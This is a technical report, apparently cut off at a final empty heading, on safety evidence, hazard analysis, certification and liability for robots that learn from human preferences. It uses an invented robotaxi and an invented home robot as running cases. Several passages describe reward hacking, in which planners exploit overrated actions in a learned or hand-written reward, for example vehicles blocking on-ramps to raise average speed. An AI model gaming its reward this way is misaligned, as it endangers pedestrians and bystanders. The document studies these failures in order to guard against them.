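# Safety evidence, certification and liability for robots that act on inferred human preferences

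## How robots infer what people want

Preference inference means estimating what people want from evidence such as how they act, which of two options they choose, or what they correct. Engineers use it for robots whose goals are hard to write down. A programmer can specify that a car must stop at a red light, but it is much harder to write a rule for how long the car should wait when a pedestrian stands near a crossing and looks at a phone, because waiting longer protects the pedestrian but delays the passenger and the traffic behind. Developers therefore collect human judgements about such scenes and train a model to reproduce them. The model's estimate can be wrong even when every part of the robot works as built, and safety standards and liability rules written for broken parts are poorly suited to that kind of error.

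A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines what the robot does based on what it senses. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action, and training adjusts the policy to make the total large. A *preference model* is the learned part of the robot that estimates which outcomes or actions people prefer. In some robots it is an explicit score that serves as the reward function, while in others the preferences are encoded in the policy without a separate score.

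### Two running cases

Two invented machines serve as examples throughout. One is a robotaxi. Its manufacturer trained the planner, the component that chooses the car's path and speed, on recorded human driving. It then tuned the planner on the choices of human raters, who watched pairs of short clips of the same scene and picked the better driving. When a pedestrian stood near a crossing, the raters tended to pick the clip with the shorter wait. The manufacturer then froze the planner, so every car in the fleet runs the same version until the next update.

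The other is a home robot that fetches and tidies. It was sold with general skills and learns its household's habits in use. Its owner thanked it when tea arrived hot and complained when the tea had cooled. The robot has now stored a preference for bringing hot drinks quickly, which no other robot of that model has learned.

### Demonstrations

The simplest method is to record people doing a task and train a policy to copy them by predicting what they did next. This needs no reward function and produces behaviour that looks human, but the training usually penalises deviations from the recording without regard to how dangerous they are. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking, where a plan that runs ahead of the human driver's path may hit the car in front, while a plan that lags behind it tends to be safe. Mean squared error, a common measure of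 copying error, penalises both plans equally if they deviate by the same amount.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which recorded behaviour would have been a good choice. The developer can then train a policy on that function. If drivers slow down beside cyclists when they could have kept their speed, the inferred reward penalises passing fast and close. One test of the result compares how often the human and the trained policy are in each kind of situation, defined for example by their speed and their distance from other road users. Researchers call this distribution over situations the occupancy measure.

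Waymo, the robotaxi company, has used the idea to produce preference data without human raters. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) started with a small model trained on recorded traffic to generate the movements of up to 128 road users over eight seconds. They generated 64 versions of each recorded scene and measured how far each was from what had happened. The measure covered collisions, distance to the road edge, clearance to others, control effort and speed, with collisions weighted ten times as heavily as speed. They treated the 16 closest versions as preferred and the 16 farthest as unpreferred. Tuning the model on these pairs raised its realism score from 0.721 to 0.739.

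The gain depended on what the engineers chose to measure. When Tian and Goel used progress alone or comfort alone, collisions increased and realism fell below its starting point, to 0.710 and 0.705 respectively. Vanhoucke's 2025 Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, show that after tuning with the full set of features, simulated traffic yielded to a pedestrian it had previously come too close to. These results concern only simulated traffic and are not evidence that Waymo tuned its onboard driver the same way.

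### Comparisons and ratings

People often find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to demonstrate the ideal or to put a number on it. The standard way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each clip gets a score r, the sum of the rewards for its individual steps, and the model predicts the raters' choice from the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

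Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1+0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit the raters' choices. If 73 raters in 100 choose the robotaxi clip with the shorter wait, training sets that clip's score about 1 higher than the other's. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies this formula to pairs of driving clips, from which annotators choose the one showing the more ethically appropriate actions.

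The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the score has no natural zero. A high score means that a clip beats the alternatives the raters saw, but all of them could be unsafe. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain the order of clips but leave the reward for each step open. A penalty for every second of waiting and a bonus for clearing the crossing early could explain the same ratings, but they would lead to different driving elsewhere. The robot's behavior also tends not to reflect minority preferences. A policy trained purely to maximize the score will take the shorter wait nearly every time, although 27 raters in 100 preferred the longer one.

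Many recent planners do without a separate score. Direct preference optimisation, a method from language models, raises the probability that the policy gives to a preferred trajectory (a planned path with its timing) and lowers the probability of the rejected one. Mathematically it is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with this quantity in place of r:

β × log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy being tuned assigns to trajectory a, π_ref(a) is the probability under a fixed reference copy, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The preference model is then built into the policy, so an assessor has no separate scoring network to examine.

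Shang and colleagues tuned a research planner on pairs of trajectories, each matching a safe, human-like trajectory with one that looked human but scored badly on safety. The planner reached 90.0 on a driving benchmark where human drivers score 94.8. The researchers built the pairs using similarity to human driving and rule-based safety scores, without asking raters to choose between trajectories. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise keeps only the quarter of a planner's candidate trajectories closest to an expert's driving, then sorts them by reward thresholds. In this literature a "preference" is often an engineer's rule, and a manufacturer's claim to have aligned a planner with human preferences does not establish whose preferences it used.

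The closest published work to the robotaxi case uses human raters. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo research dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult driving scenes. For part of the set, trained raters scored three possible five-second trajectories in each scene from 0 to 10. Every trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 each for unnecessary braking and for inefficiency such as hesitation. A trajectory that brakes needlessly and also hesitates therefore falls to 8, the same score as one with a single near miss, and raters may deduct more when several problems coincide. Because needless braking and hesitation lose points, tuning a planner on these scores discourages it from waiting.

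The same dataset uses its ratings to score new plans. A plan gets the full score of a rated trajectory if it stays inside a box around that trajectory, and a lower score the further it strays, to a minimum of 4. The box shrinks at low speed, but when the rated trajectory starts below walking pace, a plan can be two metres further forward after three seconds and still get the full score. This tolerance is reasonable for comparing research planners but large for driving near a crossing.

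Across 19 submitted planners, Xu and colleagues found only a rough correlation between how closely a planner matched a recorded drive and how highly raters scored it. One planner with among the smallest copying errors had a rater score well below most others. Poutine, which used the rater score as its reward, reached 7.986 on the hidden test, while AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded drive, reached 7.556. Xu and colleagues credit the choice of reward for Poutine's larger gain from this stage of training, but the two planners also learned from different data, and Poutine had trained on the same measure the test used. By October 2026 other research planners had passed Poutine, with scores of 8.043 and 8.046 listed in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026).

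The robotaxi's raters made one overall choice, but a developer can also ask raters about safety separately. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) did this with real people and simulated driving at intersections and U-turns, and the added safety feedback improved the learning of safe behaviour.

### Corrections and instructions

A user's correction can serve as a comparison between two actions. When a driver takes the wheel, the driver's action counts as preferred and the car's as rejected. *CoReVLA* (2025) collects such takeovers in an immersive simulator and uses them to tune a driving model by direct preference optimisation. Takeovers are useful because people intervene where the policy is weak, so the data covers rare and awkward scenes that ordinary recordings seldom contain.

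Household robots need to learn individual tastes, which comparisons pooled from many people miss because they capture only shared ones. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) make this point in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* and propose using a language model to learn them. Their research robot learns from direct instructions and from the adjustments that people make, sometimes without thinking, to its work. The language model turns both into written preferences, such as laying things flat on the table instead of stacking them, and adds these to the text it uses to plan later tasks. When the list grows too long for the model to read at once, the system condenses it into more general traits. Of two similar earlier systems that Li and colleagues cite, TidyBot infers how a person likes a room tidied and DROC learns from spoken corrections.

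The home robot in the running case condenses what it learns in this way. Condensing makes its learning useful, because nobody wants to repeat an instruction for every cup, but it could also turn "likes tea hot" into "likes things brought fast".

### Where the estimates enter a product

Learned judgements of driving quality are already in commercial use. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the company trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a second system, the Critic, evaluates the result. The Critic also flags poor driving in road logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the change before release. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* lists the Critic's criteria: safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car takes a turn and how comfortable its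 braking feels. The last two are matters of preference. Waymo also uses rider feedback to find things to improve, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned trajectory.

Waymo describes what the Critic judges in some detail but says almost nothing about where its standards come from. They may come from human ratings, rules or recorded driving. The Critic is therefore evidence that automated judging of driving style has reached a service with paying passengers, but not that tuning on raters' comparisons has. The published planners that use rater scores are research systems.

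Some cars on sale also let drivers choose a driving style. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, describes five speed profiles, from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the profile below it. The car saves the choice to the driver's profile and keeps it for the next drive. The driver states a preference directly, but the manufacturer decides how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes in a profile such as "Hurry".

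Some cars already personalise their behaviour after sale in modest ways. The driving model in Li Auto's cars can remember that a driver previously took a certain road at 80 km/h, according to 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches*. Li Auto fits the model as standard to its i8 and i6 electric cars. A 2026 Tesla update suggests destinations from the driver's routine and favours routes the driver has taken before, Electrek reported. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has announced that future releases will remember where a driver likes to park, according to Electrek, and will adapt their driving to the driver's past takeovers, according to Tesletter's *Issue 419* (2026). Adapting to takeovers would bring learning from corrections into privately owned cars, whereas the household systems described above are research projects.

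### Who answers, and for what kind of error

Several parties may be held responsible for what a preference model does. The manufacturer chose the raters, the question they answered and the training method. The operator of a robotaxi service, sometimes the same company, decides where and when the cars run. Where the law requires approval for a design to go on the road, the authority that granted it is responsible for that decision. An insurer has to price the risk and pay claims. A home robot's owner may also be held responsible, since the owner's habits supplied the training data, but may never have seen the rule the robot inferred from them. Companies try to settle some of this in advance through contracts and manuals. Tesla's Model S manual, for example, includes the sentence "You are driving Model S at all times", which could not apply to a robotaxi passenger because the passenger isn't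 driving.

They usually answer for a functional insufficiency rather than a fault in the engineering sense. A functional insufficiency is a design that works as built but is inadequate for a situation it encounters. A fault is a departure from the design, such as a dead sensor, a loose connector or code that violates its specification. Suppose the robotaxi moves off after a short wait and the pedestrian steps out. The cameras detected the pedestrian, the computer ran correctly, and the planner ranked the options much as the raters would have done. The estimate was inadequate because it applied a preference that raters formed while watching clips to a person about to walk. The home robot that hurries across a room with a full mug because its owner likes hot tea has the same kind of insufficiency if a child is playing on the floor.

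A wrong preference can also come from an ordinary software fault. If a script had swapped the labels, so that training rewarded the clips the raters rejected, an engineer could find the fault by checking the code against its specification. In the two running cases, that check finds nothing because the preference model reproduces its evidence faithfully. Repairing the car would not help, and neither would adding a duplicate computer, the usual protection, because a second copy of the same model would choose the same short wait.

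## Finding how a wrong preference estimate can cause harm

Hazard analysis for a robot that acts on inferred preferences has to start from the decisions that the preference model influences. The analyst lists those decisions, asks how the estimate behind each one could be wrong, traces each error to a person it could hurt, and ranks the results. Hazard analysis often starts instead from a machine's components, listing the ways each one can fail and working out what would happen next. That method finds nothing in the case of the robotaxi at the crossing, because no component fails.

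The robotaxi's list includes how long to wait at a crossing, how much room to leave a cyclist, whether to creep forward while waiting and where to stop for a passenger. The home robot's list includes how fast to carry things, where to put them down and how close to pass people. Neither list includes decisions that fixed code makes, such as cutting power when someone presses the stop button.

### What the established methods cover

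ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard for the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, while ISO 26262 covers faults. An analyst who follows ISO 21448 looks for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For the robotaxi's preference for short waits, the triggering condition is a pedestrian about to walk while looking at a phone. The analyst also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they were already known. The manufacturer then has to show that the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low.

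This suits preference errors better than a fault analysis does, but the analyst needs a description of the intended behaviour to judge whether the actual behaviour is insufficient. When a planner is tuned on ratings, much of that description comes from the ratings. If the raters' choices define how long the car should wait, the analyst will find no insufficiency in a car that reproduces them, even if the wait is unsafe.

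System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, starts from the losses to prevent. The analyst draws the system's controllers and the commands and feedback that pass between them. Each command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller gives it when it is dangerous, fails to give it when it is needed, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, the command "move off" is dangerous when a pedestrian is about to step out.

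The analyst next looks for reasons why a controller would do that. A common reason is that its process model, meaning its picture of the world, is wrong. At the crossing the process model is right, and the cause is the rule that turns it into a command. STPA covers such causes too. Its diagrams can also include people and organisations, so the analyst can add the raters and the instructions they received. The method also works for the home robot, which is outside the scope of ISO 21448.

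Neither method prompts the analyst to ask whose preferences the robot learned, or whether the evidence could have distinguished them from other preferences. To fill this gap, the analyst can also ask, for each decision, which other reward function would fit the same evidence and in what foreseeable situation it would lead the robot to choose differently.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The basic difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that any observed behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour as clearly as possible from the alternatives, but this does not show that the chosen reward is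 the true one.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not resolve ambiguity about what people prefer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that the ambiguity can be resolved by observing people who usually, but not always, choose the better action as they pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments. The variety of scenes in a preference model's data therefore matters more to a hazard analyst than the number of comparisons.

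Ng and Russell assumed that people act in line with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour π into a reward R and a decision process p, which turns the reward into actions and contains all of the person's biases, so that p(R) = π. The same behaviour can come from the opposite reward, −R, combined with a process that always chooses the actions that earn the least reward. For example, a driver who avoids crashes may want to avoid them and be good at it, or may want to crash but always choose the actions least likely to cause one.

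The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails because reversing both the reward and the process barely lengthens the description. A robot that acts on a reward chosen this way could do at least half as badly as the worst case.

People reject the crash-seeking driver as an explanation because of an assumption about drivers that they could not get from the behaviour alone. Less absurd explanations are harder to reject. The robotaxi's raters may have preferred the shorter wait, or they may have failed to notice the phone in a short clip. Both explanations fit their choices but call for opposite behaviour at the crossing. The developer has to assume one of them, and a hazard analysis should record that assumption (e.g. "raters noticed where the pedestrian was looking") so that somebody can check it.

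Written assumptions can still be wrong, and small errors in them can matter a great deal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Most unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. One assumption the paper tests is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the person's actual reward. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about what each action leads to.

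A small error in the discount factor can change a robot's decision. Suppose a person can go straight to a goal or stop halfway, and a reward one step away keeps 0.90 of its value for them. Adding 900 points for reaching the halfway point and subtracting 1,000 from the step after it makes no difference to this person, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. They behave the same with or without these changes, so no observation can distinguish the two rewards. But a robot that plans with a factor of 0.89 gets 900 − 890 = 10 extra points for stopping, enough to reverse a close decision. Scaling up both changes would increase the distortion from the same mismatch.

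These are worst cases, and a reward with such large offsetting terms is unlikely to describe anyone. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the learner to plausible rewards might avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward is among them. They also find that misjudging only how noisy a person's choices are is harmless, because the inferred ranking of policies stays correct. In principle, then, disagreement among the robotaxi's raters is less worrying than a mistaken belief they all share, for example about how quickly the car can stop.

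### Cues that accompany good outcomes

The results so far concern what a learner could infer from unlimited data. Experiments with limited data show that learners' errors follow patterns an analyst can look for.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They trained a neural network to estimate the reward from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, checked it on comparisons it had not seen, and then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward. As a baseline, they trained another policy directly on the true reward.

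| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding task shows how a model can predict comparisons well and still produce bad behaviour. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between their positions agrees with the distance between them. The learned reward therefore came to depend on the signed difference, which keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth, instead of on the distance, which starts to rise again. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Training had successfully maximised this incorrect reward, on which the policy averaged 277 points, compared with 124 for the policy trained on the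 true reward.

Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, and this greatly improved the reaching policy. Noise in the simulated user's choices made policies worse even though test accuracy stayed high. One set of reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's because their learner knows the person's complete policy, whereas a network trained on a finite set of noisy comparisons can learn accidental patterns in the data.

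Missing inputs caused even worse failures. In a separate feeding test, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included the food and 4% when they did not. In the second case, it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The robotaxi could have a similar gap if raters respond to where a pedestrian is looking but its planner doesn't receive that information. Training may then attribute the raters' preference to something else in the clip, such as the pedestrian's distance from the kerb.

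Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately created such a confusion. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in training for a given task the larger cube was always the same colour. For picking up the cube, a standard reward model predicted 98% of comparisons correctly with the familiar colours and 54%, little better than guessing, once they were swapped. With camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model usually favoured the wrong cube. The drop varied by task, and without images the model for pushing stayed at 99% after the swap. Collecting up to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the standard methods.

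Attaching a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", raised picking accuracy after the colour swap to 82%, or to 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. A program generated the labels and reasons, and real people may give vaguer or less accurate reasons.

Households contain many such coincidences. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until somebody moves the bowl. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) found that a method that learns only from corrections to the robot's motion could not resolve some coincidences of this kind, and it proposes that people also edit the scene. For example, if an owner keeps pushing the arm away from a laptop at the edge of a table, the robot could be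 learning to avoid either laptops or edges. Moving the laptop to the middle of the table separates the two.

### Hard optimisation finds the errors

Training and planning both search for actions that the reward model scores highly, which can include actions it overrates as well as good ones. A few errors can therefore do more harm than they would if the robot encountered them only by chance. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a driving example in which engineers wrote the reward by hand. Maximising the average speed of traffic could lead vehicles to block motorway on-ramps, since traffic that cannot join cannot slow the rest down. They note that most known examples of such exploitation involve rewards that are too high for some action. An analyst short of time should therefore look for overrated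 actions before underrated ones.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in robots that plan by search. At each step, their simulated robot generates 256 candidate plans, scores them with a learned reward and executes a weighted average. Harder search puts more of the weight on the top scorers. They proved a limit on how far the true gain from searching can fall short of the predicted gain:

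shortfall ≤ σ × √(N/k − 1)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors across the N candidates, and the planner divides its weight equally among the k best. With 256 candidates and the weight on the best 64, the factor is √3, or about 1.7. With all the weight on the single best plan, it is about 16, so the same reward model can hide a loss roughly nine times as large. This is again a worst case, but it can occur if the errors happen to inflate the scores of the top plans.

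This nearly happened with human judgements in a task where a simulated arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher true reward, and chose correctly in 97.6% of the pairs where they had a preference. A policy that copied demonstrations opened the drawer in all 10 runs. Planning with the learned reward opened it in all 20 runs when the search was gentle, but in none of 20 when the search was hard. Using 2,000 computer-generated labels made hard search safe in the drawer task, but in a task where the arm slid a plate, hard search still cut the true return from 977 to 319.

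Bakshi and Bose used simulated arms and walking robots, so the size of the effect in a driving planner is still unknown. Given their results, the analyst needs to ask the developer about the accuracy of the preference model, and also how many candidate plans the planner compares, how strongly it favours the best one, and whether people have rated the plans it chooses. Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most.

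### People whose preferences nobody collected

A robot's behaviour affects bystanders, such as pedestrians at a crossing, who neither own it nor ride in it and whose preferences were never collected. The preference model can protect them only if raters or owners had them in mind.

There is some reason for optimism when many raters contribute. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) considers a crowd whose members have different goals but agree on which actions are unsafe. It proves that, with unlimited data, a single learned reward will score every safe trajectory above every unsafe one as long as everyone's penalty for an unsafe action exceeds 2 × L × m. Here L is the number of steps in a trajectory, and m is the most that a rater's other preferences can add or subtract at each step. For 50-step trajectories in which comfort and speed are worth up to 0.1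 points a step, the guarantee requires a penalty above 10 points.

The robotaxi's raters fail this condition, because if they had all attached such a penalty to a short wait beside a distracted pedestrian, they would almost never have chosen it. The proof covers only the dangers that every rater treats as dangers. Lin and Brown show that on everything else, a group that supplies a large enough share of the comparisons determines the learned ranking by itself. In their experiments, where the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still separated safe from unsafe behaviour but overrated the majority's goals. A company that recruits its raters mainly from its passengers should expect the learned reward to favour passengers.

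The home robot has a single rater, who is usually alone with it. Suppose that each second of a delivery costs 0.1 points and that spilling hot tea on a person costs 1,000. A fast delivery takes 10 seconds and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of scalding the owner. A slow one takes 30 seconds, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Two reward functions are under consideration. One counts spills on anyone, and the other counts only spills on the owner. While the owner is alone, they give the same scores:

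- Fast: −1.0 for time and −0.5 for risk, a total of −1.5
- Slow: −3.0 for time and −0.1 for risk, a total of −3.1

The difference is 1.6 points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula both rewards give an 83% probability that the owner will choose the fast delivery. Because this probability is the same for both, no number of comparisons can change how likely one reward is relative to the other.

Then a toddler visits and plays on the floor beside the robot's route. A fast delivery now has an additional 1 in 100 chance of scalding the toddler, and a slow one 1 in 1,000.

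| Delivery | Owner alone, either reward | Toddler present, counting anyone | Toddler present, counting only the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −1.5 | −11.5 | −1.5 |
| Slow | −3.1 | −4.1 | −3.1 |
| Robot chooses | Fast | Slow | Fast |

The reward that counts only the owner makes the robot pass the toddler at full speed. The owner had not behaved selfishly, but had never had to choose between hot tea and someone else's safety, so the robot had no evidence about that choice. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) makes a similar point about a robot whose reward for placing a cup of water on a table does not stop it from spilling water on the electronics there.

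The two rewards favour different deliveries only when the toddler is close enough that the fast delivery poses an additional risk to the toddler of more than 1.6 in 1,000, compared with the slow one. Below that threshold, both favour the fast delivery. If the toddler were on the far side of the room, the robot would choose the fast delivery under either reward, so a first visit without incident would prove little.

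One comparison in the right scene provides more evidence than the thousand evenings. If the owner sees both deliveries with the toddler beside the route and picks the slow one, the odds move to about 6 to 1 in favour of the reward that counts everyone, because that choice is nearly certain under that reward and has only a 17% chance under the other. This still depends on the owner to judge the risk to the toddler. An owner who underestimates how badly tea burns a small child will pass that mistake on, and asking the same owner again will not expose it. Bakshi and Bose found the same limit in their safest method, which cannot detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who calibrates it.

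### Ranking the hazards

The usual criteria for ranking hazards are how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises and whether the person could avoid the harm. Preference errors complicate the second criterion. A frozen model repeats its error in every car. If each of 2,000 robotaxis meets 30 distracted pedestrians a day, the fleet has 60,000 such encounters daily, and an error that causes a collision once in a million encounters would cause one about every 17 days. The home robot's error exists in one household and may matter only when visitors come. It is rarer, but the manufacturer is less likely to hear of it before someone gets hurt.

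The third criterion usually counts against bystanders. A passenger can press a stop button and an owner can call out to the robot, but a toddler can do neither. The feedback also leaves out bystanders, so ratings from passengers and owners may stay high, or even rise, as the risk to other people grows. This makes satisfaction scores a poor sign of safety. The table below lists signs that an engineer could see in driving logs or a visitor could notice in the home. It also ranks the priorities for each robot, with 1 the most urgent. These rankings are judgements about invented machines, and a real manufacturer would need data on exposure and injury to support its own.

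| Decision | Error in the preference estimate | Person harmed | Observable sign | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robotaxi:** when to move off at a crossing | Raters preferred short waits in clips where the pedestrian stayed put | Pedestrian who steps out while looking at a phone | The wait is the same whether or not the pedestrian is watching the road; hard braking just after moving off | 1 |
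| **Robotaxi:** how much room to leave a cyclist | Wide passes in the clips happened on wide roads, so the reward follows road width | Cyclist on a narrow road | Clearance changes with lane width when the cyclist's position is the same | 2 |
| **Robotaxi:** whether to creep forward while waiting | The model overrates slow progress, and the planner's search exploits this | Pedestrian already on the crossing | After an update, the learned score rises and so does the number of close calls | 3 |
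| **Robotaxi:** where to stop for a passenger | Raters judged convenience for the passenger only | Cyclist forced out into traffic | Frequent stops in cycle lanes; complaints from people who were not passengers | 4 |
| **Home robot:** how fast to carry a hot drink | The reward counts spills on the owner only | Visiting toddler | Speed and route stay the same when a visitor enters the room | 1 |
| **Home robot:** where to leave medicine | The owner, living alone, likes it within easy reach | Visiting child who swallows tablets | Medicine stays on low tables during visits | 2 |
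| **Home robot:** how close to pass people | The owner steps aside out of habit, and the robot infers that close passes are welcome | Frail visitor who loses balance | Visitors step back or reach for furniture as the robot passes | 3 |
| **Home robot:** which cups to carry level | Hot drinks always came in the white mug, so the reward follows colour | Owner, scalded by tea in a glass | Careful handling stops when the same drink is in a different cup | 4 |

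## Setting limits that learned preferences cannot override

After an analyst identifies the decisions that a wrong preference estimate could make dangerous, the developer has to choose how much freedom the preference model gets in each one. A *hard limit* is a restriction on behaviour that no learned preference may override. If a home robot has too few hard limits, a visiting toddler's safety depends on what the robot happened to learn from its owner's habits. But too many would leave a robotaxi blocking junctions and a home robot unable to deliver tea.

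One way to choose which decisions to leave to the preference model is to suppose that its estimate is completely wrong, so that the robot does the opposite of what people want. For cabin temperature, or the order in which the robot tidies two rooms, the result would be annoying but harmless, so the model can control these freely. For speed or following distance, a reversed preference becomes dangerous only beyond a certain value, so the model can control them within that limit. Stopping at a red light has no such safe range, so fixed rules have to govern it.

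| Robot | Preference model decides | Preference model decides within fixed bounds | Fixed rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Cabin temperature; which of two similar routes to take | Speed below the limit; following distance above a minimum; how much longer than the minimum to wait at a crossing | Stopping at red lights and stop signs; whom to protect in an unavoidable collision |
| Home robot | Order of chores; where to keep books | Carrying speed; distance when passing people | Where to leave medicine when a child is in the home; response to the stop button |

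Whether a decision can be left to preference depends on the situation. The order of chores is usually a matter of taste, but it affects safety when one of them is switching off the hob. The bounds must also be safe to operate at, because a planner tuned for short waits will often reach them. If the minimum wait at a crossing is two seconds, the robotaxi will wait two seconds nearly every time, so the manufacturer should pick a minimum that it would accept as the car's normal behaviour.

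### What the law decides for vehicles

EU law already limits how a robotaxi may drive, whatever its preference model infers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles, including those that carry passengers within a predefined area. Annex II of the 2022 text, which the European Commission has since amended, requires the vehicle to obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in and respect speed limits. The vehicle must also keep appropriate distances from other road users, anticipate critical situations with pedestrians and cyclists, and give the highest priority to protecting human life.

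A preference model can still choose among appropriate distances. The annex sets numerical limits for vehicles whose passengers stand or travel unbelted. These vehicles may not normally exceed a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s² or change their acceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The model can use passengers' comfort ratings to adjust the ride only within these limits.

If the car cannot avoid endangering someone and can only affect whom, its driving system may not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics. The system also may not rank the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. Both rules are in the part of the annex on emergencies, so they do not clearly cover the robotaxi's short wait, which saves a passenger seconds but increases a pedestrian's risk in ordinary traffic. The duty to put human life first does cover the wait, because that duty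 applies to normal driving.

The ban on weighting still allows the robotaxi to treat people differently in some ways. Under another provision, its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the people involved are. It may leave a child extra room, but it may not use age to choose between two people when it has to endanger one of them.

Germany's road traffic act, which parliament amended in 2021 to permit driverless operation in approved areas, contains a similar ban. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that ranks human life above other legally protected interests and, if the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, does not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The section has no separate rule about people inside and outside the vehicle. It also requires a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law to put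 itself into a minimal-risk state, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. The EU annex leaves this case implicit.

### Showing that a learned reward contains no forbidden weighting

A developer is unlikely to write a forbidden weighting into a planner, but a learned reward could still contain one. Suppose raters accepted short waits more readily when the pedestrian was a young man rather than an elderly woman. Training would reproduce the difference, and inspecting the code would not reveal it. The EU rule forbids a system to "provide for" a weighting, and it is unclear whether that wording covers a weighting nobody chose.

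Removing personal characteristics from the planner's inputs is impractical. Camera images show them, and features such as height and walking speed correlate with them. The car also needs some of this information to drive carefully near children.

A tester can instead look for a forbidden weighting by generating pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in who the pedestrian is and comparing what the car does. If it makes the same choice in both scenes of all 3,000 pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that the car's choices differ in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such pairs. This figure holds only for scenes like those in the sample and for the characteristics that the tester thought to vary, so a car that passes could still have a forbidden weighting.

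The manufacturer can make a stronger argument by keeping the learned reward out of emergency choices. When every available path endangers someone, a fixed program that an assessor can read could take over and pick the path with the lowest collision probability and impact speed, treating all people as one category. The manufacturer would still need paired tests for ordinary driving, where the learned reward influences how often the car gets into such emergencies. It would also need them for perception, since a car that detects adults earlier than children protects adults better even if its planner weighs everyone equally.

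### Driving styles that met the law

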